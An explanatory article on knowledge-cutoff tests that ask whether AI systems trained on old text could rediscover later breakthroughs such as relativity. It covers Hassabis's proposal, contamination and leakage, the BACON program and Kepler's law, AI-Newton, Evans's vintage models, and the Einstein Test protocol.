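# Knowledge-cutoff tests: whether AI models can rediscover later scientific breakthroughs

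## What a knowledge-cutoff test is

A knowledge-cutoff test gives an AI system only what was known before a chosen date and checks whether it reaches an idea that people discovered later. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it came up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

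The most direct record of the proposal comes from a public conversation with Hassabis at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru on 17 February. IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026) is a lightly edited transcript. When the moderator asked what a system would have to do before he called it artificial general intelligence (AGI), Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and offered the 1911 experiment as "a true test" of whether anyone has built one. (The transcript dates Einstein's theory to 1950, evidently a slip for 1915.) He said "it's clear today's systems couldn't do that" and thought a system able to pass was still a few years away.

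Hassabis described the same benchmark at the summit itself in New Delhi, in a conversation with Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*. His formal speech there on 19 February, which Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) transcribes, does not mention it. ABC Color's *Google DeepMind prevé que la IA alcanzará la capacidad humana* (2026), a Paraguayan news report of 18 February, calls the idea the "Test de Einstein". The Bengaluru transcript does not use that name, which also belongs to a separate written protocol, the Einstein Test, that other scientists drew up. The AI researcher Owain Evans has also proposed training "vintage" language models on old text for similar purposes.

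Hassabis had been describing versions of the test for most of a year. In April 2025 he told Time magazine that his test for AGI was whether a machine could have come up with general relativity from the information that Einstein had "in the 1900s" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). He gave no cutoff year, and it is unclear whether he meant the decade or the century. He was more specific that September at the All-In Summit, where he set the cutoff at 1901 and asked for special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*). In another interview, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he spoke only of "relativity", found with the information that Einstein had at the time.

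The 1901 and 1911 cutoffs test different things, though each falls four years before the theory the model has to find was published. A model with a 1901 cutoff has to find special relativity, which says that observers in steady motion all measure the same speed of light and so must disagree about lengths and times. A model with a 1911 cutoff has to find general relativity, which explains gravity as a curving of space and time around matter. Its training text already includes special relativity, six years of other physicists' discussion of it, and Einstein's own early papers on gravity.

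### Posing a problem and solving one

All the versions rest on a distinction between answering a question and thinking of one worth asking. Hassabis told Perrigo he was fairly sure that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. He wanted to know whether a machine could come up with a set of conjectures as interesting as those. At the All-In Summit he made the same point with the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion and found new strategies, but he said no AI system could invent a game as elegant as Go. He called the missing ability an intuitive leap and thought it might work through analogy, when a scientist spots a pattern in one subject that fits another.

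Later events have supported his view about solving problems. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) reported that an AI system had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called it real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions. He also noted that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Someone else had posed the problem, and Hassabis's test is supposed to remove that help.

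Creativity was one of several weaknesses he saw in current systems. In Bengaluru he also listed continual learning, long-term planning and "jagged" ability, meaning that a model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then fail an easy sum when someone words it differently. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports that he gave much the same list in New Delhi. A relativity test would measure only some of these abilities. If a system derived the field equations of gravity but made arithmetic mistakes the next day, the test probably wouldn't reveal the problem. It therefore looks incomplete as a test of AGI on his own broad definition, and makes more sense as a test of originality.

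The test is also in some tension with another remark Hassabis made in Bengaluru. Asked about scientific taste, the sense of which problems deserve attention, he guessed that machines will need to do their own experiments to acquire it. A model that learns from a fixed set of old documents does no experiments.

Because he treats the test as a mark of AGI, his AGI forecasts are also rough forecasts of when a machine will pass it. In September 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, and in New Delhi he said five to eight. In May 2026 he told Axios that he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

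### Why an ordinary model cannot take the test

Any current chatbot can explain general relativity competently. Because of how developers make these systems, this doesn't show whether the chatbot could have thought of the theory.

A large language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text. At each point it assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Information that helps prediction tends to end up in the parameters. Einstein's equations end up there because they appear in many textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedia articles.

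After pretraining, a model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In post-training, developers train it to answer, using examples of good replies and ratings of its own replies by people or other models. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, but the model can still learn facts from it.

The knowledge cutoff is the date at which the training text stops. For makers of commercial chatbots, it is mostly a nuisance that they can work around with web search. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis said in a stage interview in Davos that today's AI has a "goldfish brain" because a model can look things up, but what it finds does not change the model and is gone after the session. The cutoff applies only to what training put into the parameters, so in a knowledge-cutoff test, a model with web search switched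 on can still find later discoveries.

Researchers call a language model test contaminated when its answers appear in the model's training text. A high score may then reflect memory instead of the reasoning the test was meant to measure. Contamination is extreme when a modern model is tested on general relativity, because the theory is among the most explained ideas in physics.

A little probability makes the trouble exact. Suppose a model is either a discoverer, able to work out the theory from earlier physics, or a reciter, able only to repeat what it has read. The evidence in a correct answer is the ratio

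P(correct answer | discoverer) / P(correct answer | reciter).

For a model trained on everything, a discoverer and a reciter would both succeed with probability close to 1, so the ratio is about 1 and a correct answer should not change anyone's opinion. A cutoff is a way of pushing the reciter's probability towards zero, but even a modest amount of later information removes much of the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a discoverer would succeed in 40% of attempts. If a reciter had picked up enough later information to succeed in 20%, a success would only double the odds that the model is a discoverer. If the reciter would succeed in only 1%, a success would multiply the odds by 40.

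Knowledge-cutoff tests filter training text by date because deleting only the pages about a discovery would miss many traces of it. Relativity, for example, turns up in explanations of satellite navigation, astronomy books that never name it, novels with black holes in them, and modern physicists' writing about older physics. A date cutoff removes all of these, including documents that nobody would have thought to list. It also removes most of the text ever written, including a lot that has no bearing on the answer but would make the model more capable.

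### The four parts of a test

Any knowledge-cutoff test needs a body of knowledge for the model to learn from, a question, a target (the later discovery the model should reach) and a judge to decide whether it did. Hassabis named the body of knowledge and the target, but he did not say in any of his versions what the model would be asked or who would judge its answer. Later knowledge can enter through the question or the judge as easily as through the training text.

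Information from after the cutoff can enter the training text through a document with the wrong date, such as a 1960 reprint that a library files under 1905 or an old book to which an editor has added a modern preface. This is called leakage, and it has already happened. 张, drawing on an article in *Nature*, describes a model called talkie that the computer scientist Nick Levine and his colleagues meant to train only on text from before 1931, but that could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. Leakage can also occur in post-training, because old books contain few conversations between a person and a chatbot and developers have to supply them. Talkie's developers built dialogues from historical etiquette manuals, letters, recipes and encyclopedias, but a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the human side, according to BestHub's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s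 Relativity?*, a second-hand account.

A test question can reveal later knowledge if its author, knowing the answer, mentions exactly the facts that turned out to matter. A physicist in 1911 could not tell which of many unexplained observations would overturn Newton's theory of gravity. A prompt that mentions only the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit spares the model some of the sorting Einstein had to do. A prompt can also reveal much more. When the independent researcher Michael Hla tested Machina Mirabilis, his model of pre-1900 text, he supplied Einstein's elevator thought experiment, as 张 notes. In it, a person in a closed elevator cannot tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the elevator is accelerating upwards. That equivalence was one of the main ideas from which Einstein built his theory of gravity.

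Choosing the target itself relies on later knowledge. Whoever picks general relativity knows that a better theory of gravity existed and that the evidence available in 1911 was enough for someone to find it. Physicists at the time knew neither, and some worked on rival theories that later failed. A test with a single right answer gives no credit for a sensible theory of that kind. Tests on discoveries already made are called retrospective. A prospective test, on a problem that nobody has solved, avoids this hindsight but has no known answer to mark against.

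Finally, the judge can read modern physics into old words. For example, a model might write that a heavy body "strains the medium about it, so that light passes it in a bent path". A judge who has studied relativity may see curved spacetime there, while a physicist of 1911 might have seen one more theory of the ether, the substance that many then thought carried light. Using a second language model as the judge is common and cheap, but it does not help, because that model has also been trained on modern physics. If its scores are used in training, its modern knowledge can shape the model under test. BestHub reports that talkie's post-training used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge.

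### Four ways to withhold the answer

The simplest way to keep the answer from a model is to train a new one from scratch on old text alone. Adding old books to an existing model would not work, because modern models have all learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models produced. *Introducing talkie* makes this point about its own model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Models of this kind come closest to what Hassabis described, but they are small, while current commercial models train on trillions of tokens. When a vintage model fails, it is hard to tell whether the discovery required too large a leap or the model understood physics too poorly.

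An experimenter who wants a strong model can take an existing one and ask it about something discovered after its training stopped. The experimenter doesn't have to build anything, and the model keeps its full ability. But there are few good targets, because a model whose training ended a year or two ago can only be tested on discoveries made since then, and few of those compare with relativity. Discoveries are also hard to date exactly, because ideas circulate in talks and draft papers before official publication.

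Another way to start from a modern model is unlearning, which means training it further to try to remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest. In principle, this lets researchers test a capable model on a famous discovery. But the model may keep the knowledge in a form that their checks miss, and related knowledge that later scientists wrote down with the answer in mind may still hint at that answer.

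The remaining option is to ask for a law that nobody has written down. For example, an experimenter can simulate a world in which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square, give the model measurements from that world, and ask what rule governs it. The model cannot recite the answer. But people made up these laws, usually by altering known ones, and the experimenter has already decided what needs explaining and which measurements are relevant. Recovering the cube is closer to fitting a curve than to what Hassabis asked for, which was to notice that the accepted account of gravity needed replacing.

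## An early case: the BACON program and Kepler's third law

Researchers were already arguing in the 1980s over whether BACON, a series of computer programs that fitted formulas to other people's measurements, was making discoveries. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow developed the programs from the late 1970s, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. Their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery* gives their fullest description of BACON. *Computerized Creativity*, a review of the book in The Scientist, credits the group's programs with laws associated with Boyle, Ohm, Kepler, Coulomb, Snell, Black and Joule.

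BACON consisted of a few rules for handling tables of numbers, and people supplied both the rules and the tables. Unlike a language model, it had no training text through which later knowledge could leak. Any help from hindsight had to come through the rules or the tables, which makes such help easier to see than in a modern system.

The group built BACON to test a theory about people. Simon and two colleagues had proposed in 1958 that creative thinking uses the same processes as ordinary problem solving, applied with great persistence to vaguer problems. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, explained how a program could test this. They described these processes precisely enough for a computer to run them, then gave the program a problem that a real scientist had faced. They used historical accounts to establish what people knew at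 the time of the discovery and how they thought about the problem. If the program could get from there to the law, the processes were sufficient to explain the discovery. This is close to a knowledge-cutoff test, except that the experimenters relied on their reading of history instead of a date filter.

### From a table of numbers to a law

The earliest version, BACON.1, uses three rules. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity stays constant, it states a law. Each new ratio or product becomes another column in the table, and the program applies the same rules to it.

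Under Kepler's third law, published in 1619, the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to orbit the Sun) is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. BACON.1 started from three idealised planets, with distances D of 1, 4 and 9 and periods P of 1, 8 and 27.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
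| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. Because D²/P rises as D/P falls, the program multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. It outputs this as a law. The program doesn't need the concept of a square or a cube, because the powers build up as it multiplies earlier columns together.

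The three planets never existed. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, a critique from Ghent University, quotes an admission in the 1987 book that the numbers "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". He also points out that other formulas fit them just as well. One is

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5,

which gives exactly 1, 8 and 27. The two formulas only come apart with more data: for a fourth planet at distance 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. Heeffer calls the quadratic simpler, which is debatable for a formula with three arbitrary constants. But he is right that nothing in three data points favours Kepler's version. BACON.1 arrived at it because its rules build ratios and products.

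A later version, BACON.3, worked with the six real planets that Kepler knew. Its input was each planet's distance and the changing angle between the planet and a fixed star, as seen from the Sun. From the angles it calculated s, the number of degrees the planet moves in a day. (For the Earth this is 0.986, or 360 divided by 365.25.) The same rules then lead to a constant D³s², which is Kepler's law again, since a planet's daily motion is inversely proportional to its period. Heeffer labels the final column of his table D³s and attributes the mismatch in the Earth's figures to the program's error tolerance. His numbers fit well once the label is corrected to D³s², which comes to about 0.97 for every planet except Saturn, whose slope s the table rounds to 0.033.

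BACON's rules may have been written with hindsight. Heeffer suspects that the group set them up to find Kepler's law, and Bradshaw and colleagues say they debugged the early versions mainly on data for the laws of Kepler, Ohm and Snell. Their best answer is Black's law, which they did not have in mind when they built the program. The law predicts the final temperature of a mixture of two substances that start at different temperatures. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black worked it out around 1760 from measurements that were at least 25 years old and had confused everyone else.

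BACON changes one thing at a time. With equal amounts of water, the final temperature is a linear function of each starting temperature, with a slope of 1/2. Changing the masses shows how to weight the two temperatures. When mercury replaces one of the portions of water, the formula no longer fits, so the program assigns each substance a new number that makes it fit again. Black called that number specific heat. It was not in the table, so in this case BACON did invent a concept, although the orderly sequence of experiments made it easy to find what the formula was missing.

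### Kepler's numbers without their labels

If BACON's rules resemble human thinking, people given the same numbers should find the same law in a similar way. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, tested this with 14 people. They gave the participants figures equivalent to Kepler's, the planets' distances from the Sun and their periods, without saying what the numbers measured. Four of the 14 worked out Kepler's law, in which the period is proportional to the distance raised to the power 3/2, and one more nearly did. Records of their work showed that the participants mostly tried one kind of function after another, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

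Hiding the labels serves the same purpose as a cutoff date, because anyone who recognised the planets might remember the law from school. It is only a partial barrier, because the participants' modern schooling had also taught them to write relations as formulas with exponents, a notation that became standard after Kepler's death.

The experiment suggests, as Simon argued, that finding the 3/2 power from two columns of numbers takes no special genius. It also makes BACON seem a weaker explanation of what Kepler did. Kepler wrote that the law agreed with his seventeen years of labour on the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. He first thought of it on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a mistake in his calculations, and came back to it on 15 May. He did plenty of other work during the seventeen years, but if four people in 14 can find the relation in a laboratory, fitting a function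 was probably not what delayed him.

### Choosing the two columns

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that BACON's makers had done the hard part before the program started. They called this part high-level perception, the process by which a person makes sense of a mass of raw information and arrives at a particular way of representing it. They wrote that researchers usually do this by hand, coding the data into "a near-optimal form" before the machine begins (quoted in Moson's course notes, *Chapter 4 Salient Sentences*). Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, so they called giving the program two tidy columns "20-20 hindsight". In their view, BACON worked only in a world of "hand-picked, pre-structured data" (both quoted in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*).

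Kepler's own work shows how wide the choice was. In 1596 he published a theory that related the planets' distances to the five Platonic solids (the cube, the tetrahedron and so on) nested inside one another. In 1599 he calculated the distances from musical ratios instead and got 1.505 for Mars, against 1.520 from observation. Heeffer notes that the book containing the third law, *Harmonices Mundi*, is full of comparisons of this kind. A program that received only D and P could not have spent time on the Platonic solids.

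Someone has to think of the columns before a computer can compare them, even though testing every pair is easy (20 columns make only 190 pairs). "Average distance from the Sun" is an obvious thing to tabulate only for a person who already believes that the planets go round the Sun. BACON.3's angles make this especially clear, because they are measured from the Sun and nobody in Kepler's time could observe them directly. Working them out from a moving Earth takes the Copernican model and a lot of geometry, and Heeffer found no table like BACON.3's in *Harmonices Mundi*.

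Adding columns also adds coincidental patterns. Heeffer's example is the Titus-Bode law, an eighteenth-century formula that gives the planets' distances as 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It works well as far as Uranus, if the dwarf planet Ceres fills the gap at k = 8, but fails for Neptune. A program that reports a law whenever something comes out constant cannot distinguish this sort of pattern from Kepler's law. Newton later derived Kepler's law from a theory of gravity that also explained much else, but nobody had that theory in 1619.

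The critics' best evidence comes from refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one material into another. Under Snell's law, the sine of the incoming angle divided by the sine of the outgoing angle is constant for any given pair of materials. BACON.4 received the sines ready-made. In a footnote that Heeffer quotes, the group wrote that they "simply told the system to examine the sines". BACON.5 instead received the lengths of two sides of a triangle, whose ratio is the sine.

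The 1987 book claimed that earlier scientists had essentially the same data as BACON and missed the law of refraction because they accepted a loose fit. Heeffer examined the table that scholars had relied on for centuries, which the astronomer Ptolemy compiled in the second century. For light entering water from air, all eight of Ptolemy's rows match the formula r = 33i/40 − i²/400 exactly, where i is the incoming angle in degrees and r the outgoing one. A program working from the historical data would have found a wrong law that fit perfectly.

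Heeffer thinks the table is so regular because ancient astronomers customarily adjusted their figures to make the steps between them shrink evenly. Kepler, who used a nearly identical table by the medieval writer Witelo, saw what had happened. He wrote that Witelo must have altered his measurements, because the steps between them changed by the same 30 minutes of arc each time. Deciding that a table was doctored is one of the things a scientist may have to do before looking for a law in it, and BACON had no rule for it. (Kepler still failed to find the sine law. He tried a series of geometrical ratios and missed the right one.)

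Heeffer goes further and says that Kepler reached his third law by the opposite of BACON's method, starting with mathematical proportions and checking them against observations. This fits Kepler's habits elsewhere, but it remains a guess because he left no account of how he thought of this law. Bradshaw and colleagues were just as confident of the opposite view. They called the law "pure Baconian induction" because no theory of the time dictated its form, but that doesn't settle how Kepler came to compare a planet's orbital period with its distance from the sun.

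Simon's group had conceded a good deal before the 1992 critique appeared. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote in 1983 that discovery also includes gathering data, inventing instruments and testing theories, and that they were modelling mainly the path from data to laws. *The Search for Regularity*, a 1984 report by Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, described four aspects of discovery and treated BACON as dealing only with numerical laws. In their 1987 book, the group guessed that inducing laws from data might take up only 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time. Heeffer thinks even 1 percent is too high, because people so rarely find a quantitative law. On this reading, the group claimed that BACON explains one step and other programs could explain the rest.

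Chalmers and colleagues rejected that division of labour. They argued that perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, so no separate "representation module" could supply the program with ready-made data. In Kepler's case, this would mean that he cared about distances and periods because of his ideas about the Sun and harmony, and that a module without those ideas could not have picked the same columns. Simon thought that scientists also search among problems, instruments and ways of representing things, using the same general methods they use to search for laws. He may have been right, and the 1992 argument by Chalmers and colleagues doesn't prove that a program could never do this. But BACON did none of that searching, so its successes are not evidence for Simon's view. As a test of whether a machine could have made Kepler's discovery, BACON had the same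 flaw as a prompt that mentions only the relevant facts, because it left out the work that seems to have taken Kepler most of his time.

### What a 2025 system still gets in advance

Programs that recover known laws from data have become much more capable since BACON. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, describe a system from Peking University that they say works "without supervision or prior physical knowledge". They ran it on 46 simulated experiments involving balls, springs, inclined planes and orbiting bodies. In up to 1,200 rounds of analysis, it found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy. It defined mass for itself, sometimes by how far a ball stretches a spring and sometimes by how fast the ball oscillates on one. When a law that holds in several experiments fails in another, AI-Newton tries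 to repair it by adding a term. For example, kinetic energy is conserved when balls collide elastically but not when a spring is involved, so the system adds a term for elastic potential energy. It also does some of the selecting that Chalmers and colleagues found missing from BACON, by choosing which experiment to analyse next and which concepts to combine.

The developers still build in a lot before the system starts. They specify the types of object and the quantities an experiment can measure, which are positions, distances, the lengths of springs, and time. They also supply the geometry of each set-up, down to how the springs attach to the balls. The system can add, subtract, multiply, divide, take whole-number powers and differentiate, and its formal language already has forms for properties of objects, universal constants and sums over all objects. Every law must state that some quantity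 either stays constant or equals zero. The developers knew Newtonian mechanics when they made these choices, which suit it very well.

The data also come from simulations that solve the equations of motion and then add random error, so they are certain to contain the regularities. (AI-Newton is not a language model with textbooks to recall, so its developers did not need the invented laws that researchers use to test language models.) The only forces in the simulations are elastic forces, gravity near the ground and gravitation between distant bodies, with no friction or air resistance. Fang and colleagues report that the system still finds the important laws when some experiments are removed at random, so it does not depend on any one well-chosen set-up. A test closer to Kepler's situation would add experiments that have nothing to do with the answer. People in the seventeenth century had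 to work out for themselves that friction was a distraction and that a falling ball and an orbiting planet belong in the same study, whereas AI-Newton's developers settled both questions when they chose the 46 experiments.

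## Evans's vintage models and the Einstein Test protocol

BACON and AI-Newton both worked on data that people had chosen for them. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, whose examples run up to 2024, Evans proposed training a language model on everything written up to some date, relevant or not, and then asking it for ideas that came later.

The cutoff could be as recent as 2019 or as early as 200 AD. For scientific invention, Evans suggested 1989 and 1600. A model with a 1989 cutoff would try to reinvent ideas that had since proved good, such as the web, quantum computing, blockchains, transformers (the neural network design behind today's language models) and behavioural economics. A model with a 1600 cutoff would have targets including Newton's laws, probability theory and evolution. Evans thought these older ideas might be simpler than the recent ones but still very difficult to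 reach from what people knew in 1600.

Two of Evans's five targets for the 1989 model are older than its cutoff. Richard Feynman had proposed quantum computers by 1982, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published one of the founding papers of behavioural economics in 1979. The model's training data could include both ideas. Blockchains and transformers are safer choices because they came after 1989.

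Evans didn't expect a bare model to do any of this. He thought it would need a lot of software around it to look things up, do calculations and perhaps run experiments, and he suggested starting with very simple inventions. He also thought the models could be used to test forecasting. An experimenter could give a 2019 model the early news of the Covid-19 pandemic and see how well it predicted the next six months.

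His rule for what a model may learn is looser than a date filter. A model of Roman times could learn from photographs of a bee or a cracking egg, because Romans could see such things even if they left no accurate pictures of them. Somebody then has to judge, for each item, whether people of the time could have known it. He also accepted that leakage can never be zero, since people preserve what they care about. The surviving record of 1900 leans towards whatever turned out to matter, and checking dates can't correct that.

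### Too little old text

Evans estimated that a strong model might need 50 trillion words of training text and cost more than $200 million to train. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are about half of one percent of that amount of text. According to *Introducing talkie*, its developers think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, which would still be only a few percent of Evans's estimate.

Evans's partial answer was that most of what is missing from earlier decades is casual writing, such as Reddit threads, and a model meant for science may not need much of it. Scientific papers, statistics and encyclopedias survive from 1990, 1950 and even 1900. He admitted that much practical engineering knowledge from around 1800 was never written down, though some of it might be recoverable from pictures of old machines. His argument seems stronger for 1990 than for 1900, because the scientific literature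 of 1900 is good but small, and a model probably needs a lot of ordinary text before it can reason competently about that literature.

Evans would have another language model rewrite each document many times, keeping the content but varying the wording and order, to get more training data out of the old text. The copies add no facts, but a model tends to learn a fact more reliably after training on it in several forms. Using a modern model for the rewriting is risky because it has also been trained on later work. If it paraphrased an 1895 paper on the ether, it might make a confused passage clearer than the author could have.

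Evans proposed getting around this by bootstrapping. A developer would train a weak model on clean text from before 1900, have that model write the variations, and train a stronger model on the result. This adds no modern material beyond what was already in the original text, but it does introduce the weak model's mistakes. Those would probably be worst in mathematical physics, where a relativity test needs accuracy most. Talkie's developers haven't tried this for pretraining, but they hope that vintage models can eventually replace the modern judge in their post-training.

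To save money, he also suggested training a model on text in date order and copying it at the cutoff. One copy would go over the old text again while the other continued with later text, so the two models would share the cost of most of a training run. Evans thought they might turn out slightly worse, because the character of the text changes during training. This method would suit Hassabis's two versions of the relativity test, since a single run could branch at both 1901 and 1911.

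Another idea was to train one model on everything up to 2024, with a date on every document, and then prompt it to answer as of a chosen year. Evans didn't count this as a true vintage model, because later knowledge might contaminate its answers, but he thought it could do supporting tasks for one. It would be useless on its own for a discovery test because, like an ordinary chatbot, it would already have been trained on the later discoveries.

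### How surprising was relativity?

Evans also wanted to measure how original an idea was when it appeared, and he gave special relativity and Shakespeare's plays as examples. An experimenter could show a model trained up to the year before a work appeared the work itself and calculate how improbable the text was to the model:

surprisal = −log₂ P(text) / (length of the text in bytes)

A byte is roughly one letter of English. If the model gave each successive letter a probability of one half, the text would score 1 bit per byte. A passage it had memorised would score close to 0.

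Talkie's developers have since tried something like this with news. They calculated the model's surprisal for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". Average surprisal rose for events after the 1930 cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Measuring the originality of a theory this way would be harder, because surprisal depends on the wording as well as the idea. Einstein wrote his 1905 paper in German, and English translations date only from about 1920, so an English model's surprisal would partly reflect a later translator's prose. Nonsense also has high surprisal. A fairer measure would compare plain statements of Einstein's theory and a rival theory, both written in the same period style. If the gap in surprisal between them shrank as the cutoff moved from 1880 to 1904, that would be some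 evidence of how far physics had already moved towards relativity.

Evans also suggested giving the model hints towards the insight and seeing whether it could work out the rest. An advantage of this test is that experimenters can grade the result by counting how many hints the model needed.

### The Einstein Test, applied to 1905

Evans described a kind of model and possible uses for it, but gave no procedure for deciding whether the model had made a discovery. In his 2025 blog post *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery it should not know about yet, to see whether it would start asking the right questions.

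Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) proposed a full procedure, the Einstein Test, in a January preprint titled *The Einstein Test*. They presented passing it as a sign that a machine might develop superintelligence. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), now including the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone, offered a shorter version as a test of whether AI can produce transformative science. Their two-page opinion article, also titled *The Einstein Test*, appeared in the magazine Communications of the ACM. Neither paper reports a trial of the test, but both use special relativity as their example, so we can work through the procedure and see where it would run into trouble.

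Before developers learn the target, they give the testing team their system's architecture, specification and training procedure, so they can't prepare for it. They submit instructions rather than a trained model because the system may learn only from material that the committee supplies. This rule excludes every existing chatbot. It also requires a new training run for each target, which Evans estimates would cost perhaps $200 million, unless the testers use something like his branching method.

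Reviewers would need to check the architecture as well as the training plan. Physicists have built neural networks for particle data whose design includes the symmetry of special relativity, and a system like that would start with much of the answer.

A committee of experts picks a breakthrough that the developers have not seen and assembles all the knowledge available before it was made. The system can train on this dataset and consult it during the test.

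The phrase "up to that point" is hard to apply to Einstein's 1905 paper, which reached its journal on 30 June. Hendrik Lorentz had published nearly the same equations in 1904, as part of a theory that kept the ether, and Henri Poincaré corrected them in a note of 5 June 1905. Einstein later said that he had not known of this work. A dataset that stopped the day before his paper arrived would contain both, and one that stopped at the end of 1903 would contain neither. Under the preprint's protocol, anyone who proposes a target should justify the cutoff date. This is sensible, but a committee could justify either of these dates.

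Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the model has an advantage, since no person could read everything available at a given moment. Evans saw this as an opportunity. He wanted to train a model on both the Chinese and the European books of some past century, which no scholar of the time had read together, and see what resulted. The extra reading is more of a problem for a test meant to simulate Einstein's situation.

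The testers then give the system opening guidance on which unsolved problem to work on. The 2026 article warns against letting hindsight act as a "guiding hand" here. The preprint adds that the questions must not contain the answer or even suggest that one exists. For special relativity, both give the sample task of explaining time dilation or the behaviour of light and electromagnetic waves.

Time dilation is the slowing of a clock that moves relative to the observer, and it is a consequence of special relativity. The usual derivation imagines a clock in which a flash of light bounces between two mirrors a distance L apart. For someone travelling with the clock, a tick takes 2L/c, where c is the speed of light. For someone who sees the clock go past sideways at speed v, the light follows a longer, slanted path. If the speed of light is the same for both of them, Pythagoras's theorem gives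 the length t of a tick for the second person:

(ct/2)² = L² + (vt/2)², so t = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The tick takes longer, so the moving clock runs slow. This depends on the assumption that both people measure the same speed of light, which the system is supposed to come up with.

By 1905 nobody had observed a moving clock run slow, so physicists had no such effect to explain. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the effect is about a sixth of a second per year, and all the clocks on Earth move together anyway. Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell made the first direct measurement in 1938. Joseph Larmor had noticed by 1900 that in an ether theory the electrons in a moving body should orbit more slowly, but this was a by-product of his calculations.

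The sample question gives away a consequence of the theory. A system told that moving clocks run slow can work backwards to the cause, which is much easier than what Einstein did. Leaving out the details wouldn't help much, because the term "time dilation" would mean nothing to a system trained on text from before 1905. The testers would have to define it, and the definition would give the same hint. Historians on the committee would probably catch this in a real test. Still, five authors missed it in the same paragraph where they warned about hindsight, which suggests the mistake is easy to make.

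The other half of the question, about light, is better because it concerns a puzzle that people recognized at the time. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel times of light along two perpendicular paths and found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, many physicists kept the ether anyway, and Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shorten enough to cancel the expected signal. In a lecture in 1900, Lord Kelvin named the motion of bodies through the ether as one of two "clouds" over physics. A prompt built from his lecture would at least contain no modern wording.

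The preprint recommends having historians reconstruct the questions that motivated the discoverer. Einstein's 1905 paper opens with one. When a magnet and a wire loop move relative to each other, the current depends only on their relative motion, yet the theory of the day explained it differently depending on which of them moved. That question would be authentic, but it would also be a very strong hint, because it directs attention to relative motion. Choosing that puzzle out of all the others was arguably part of the discovery. Wolf thought AI systems lacked the skill of asking such questions, but the Einstein Test supplies the questions.

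A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for an experimental result, they provide the data, as long as scientists of the time had it or could have obtained it. If the experiment wasn't feasible then, the system may design its own way of doing it. This partly answers Hassabis's worry that a machine can't acquire scientific taste without experiments.

The rule works less well when the experiments of the period were wrong. Around 1905 Walter Kaufmann was measuring how the mass of an electron appears to grow with its speed, and his figures favoured Max Abraham's rival theory over the formula that Lorentz and Einstein shared. If the system asked for this measurement, the rule would let the team either pass on Kaufmann's numbers or obtain new ones by repeating the experiment properly or simulating it. Kaufmann's numbers would push the system away from the target,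 while new ones would give it better evidence than anyone had in 1905.

Cost is another difficulty. The preprint allows the team to refuse an experiment that is far more expensive than those the historical discovery required. Einstein did no experiments for special relativity, so on a strict reading the team could refuse nearly every experiment. Repeated refusals might suggest to the system that the answer needs no new data. The 2026 article has no such exemption and says the team must ensure that an experiment designed by the system is carried out, which could be very expensive.

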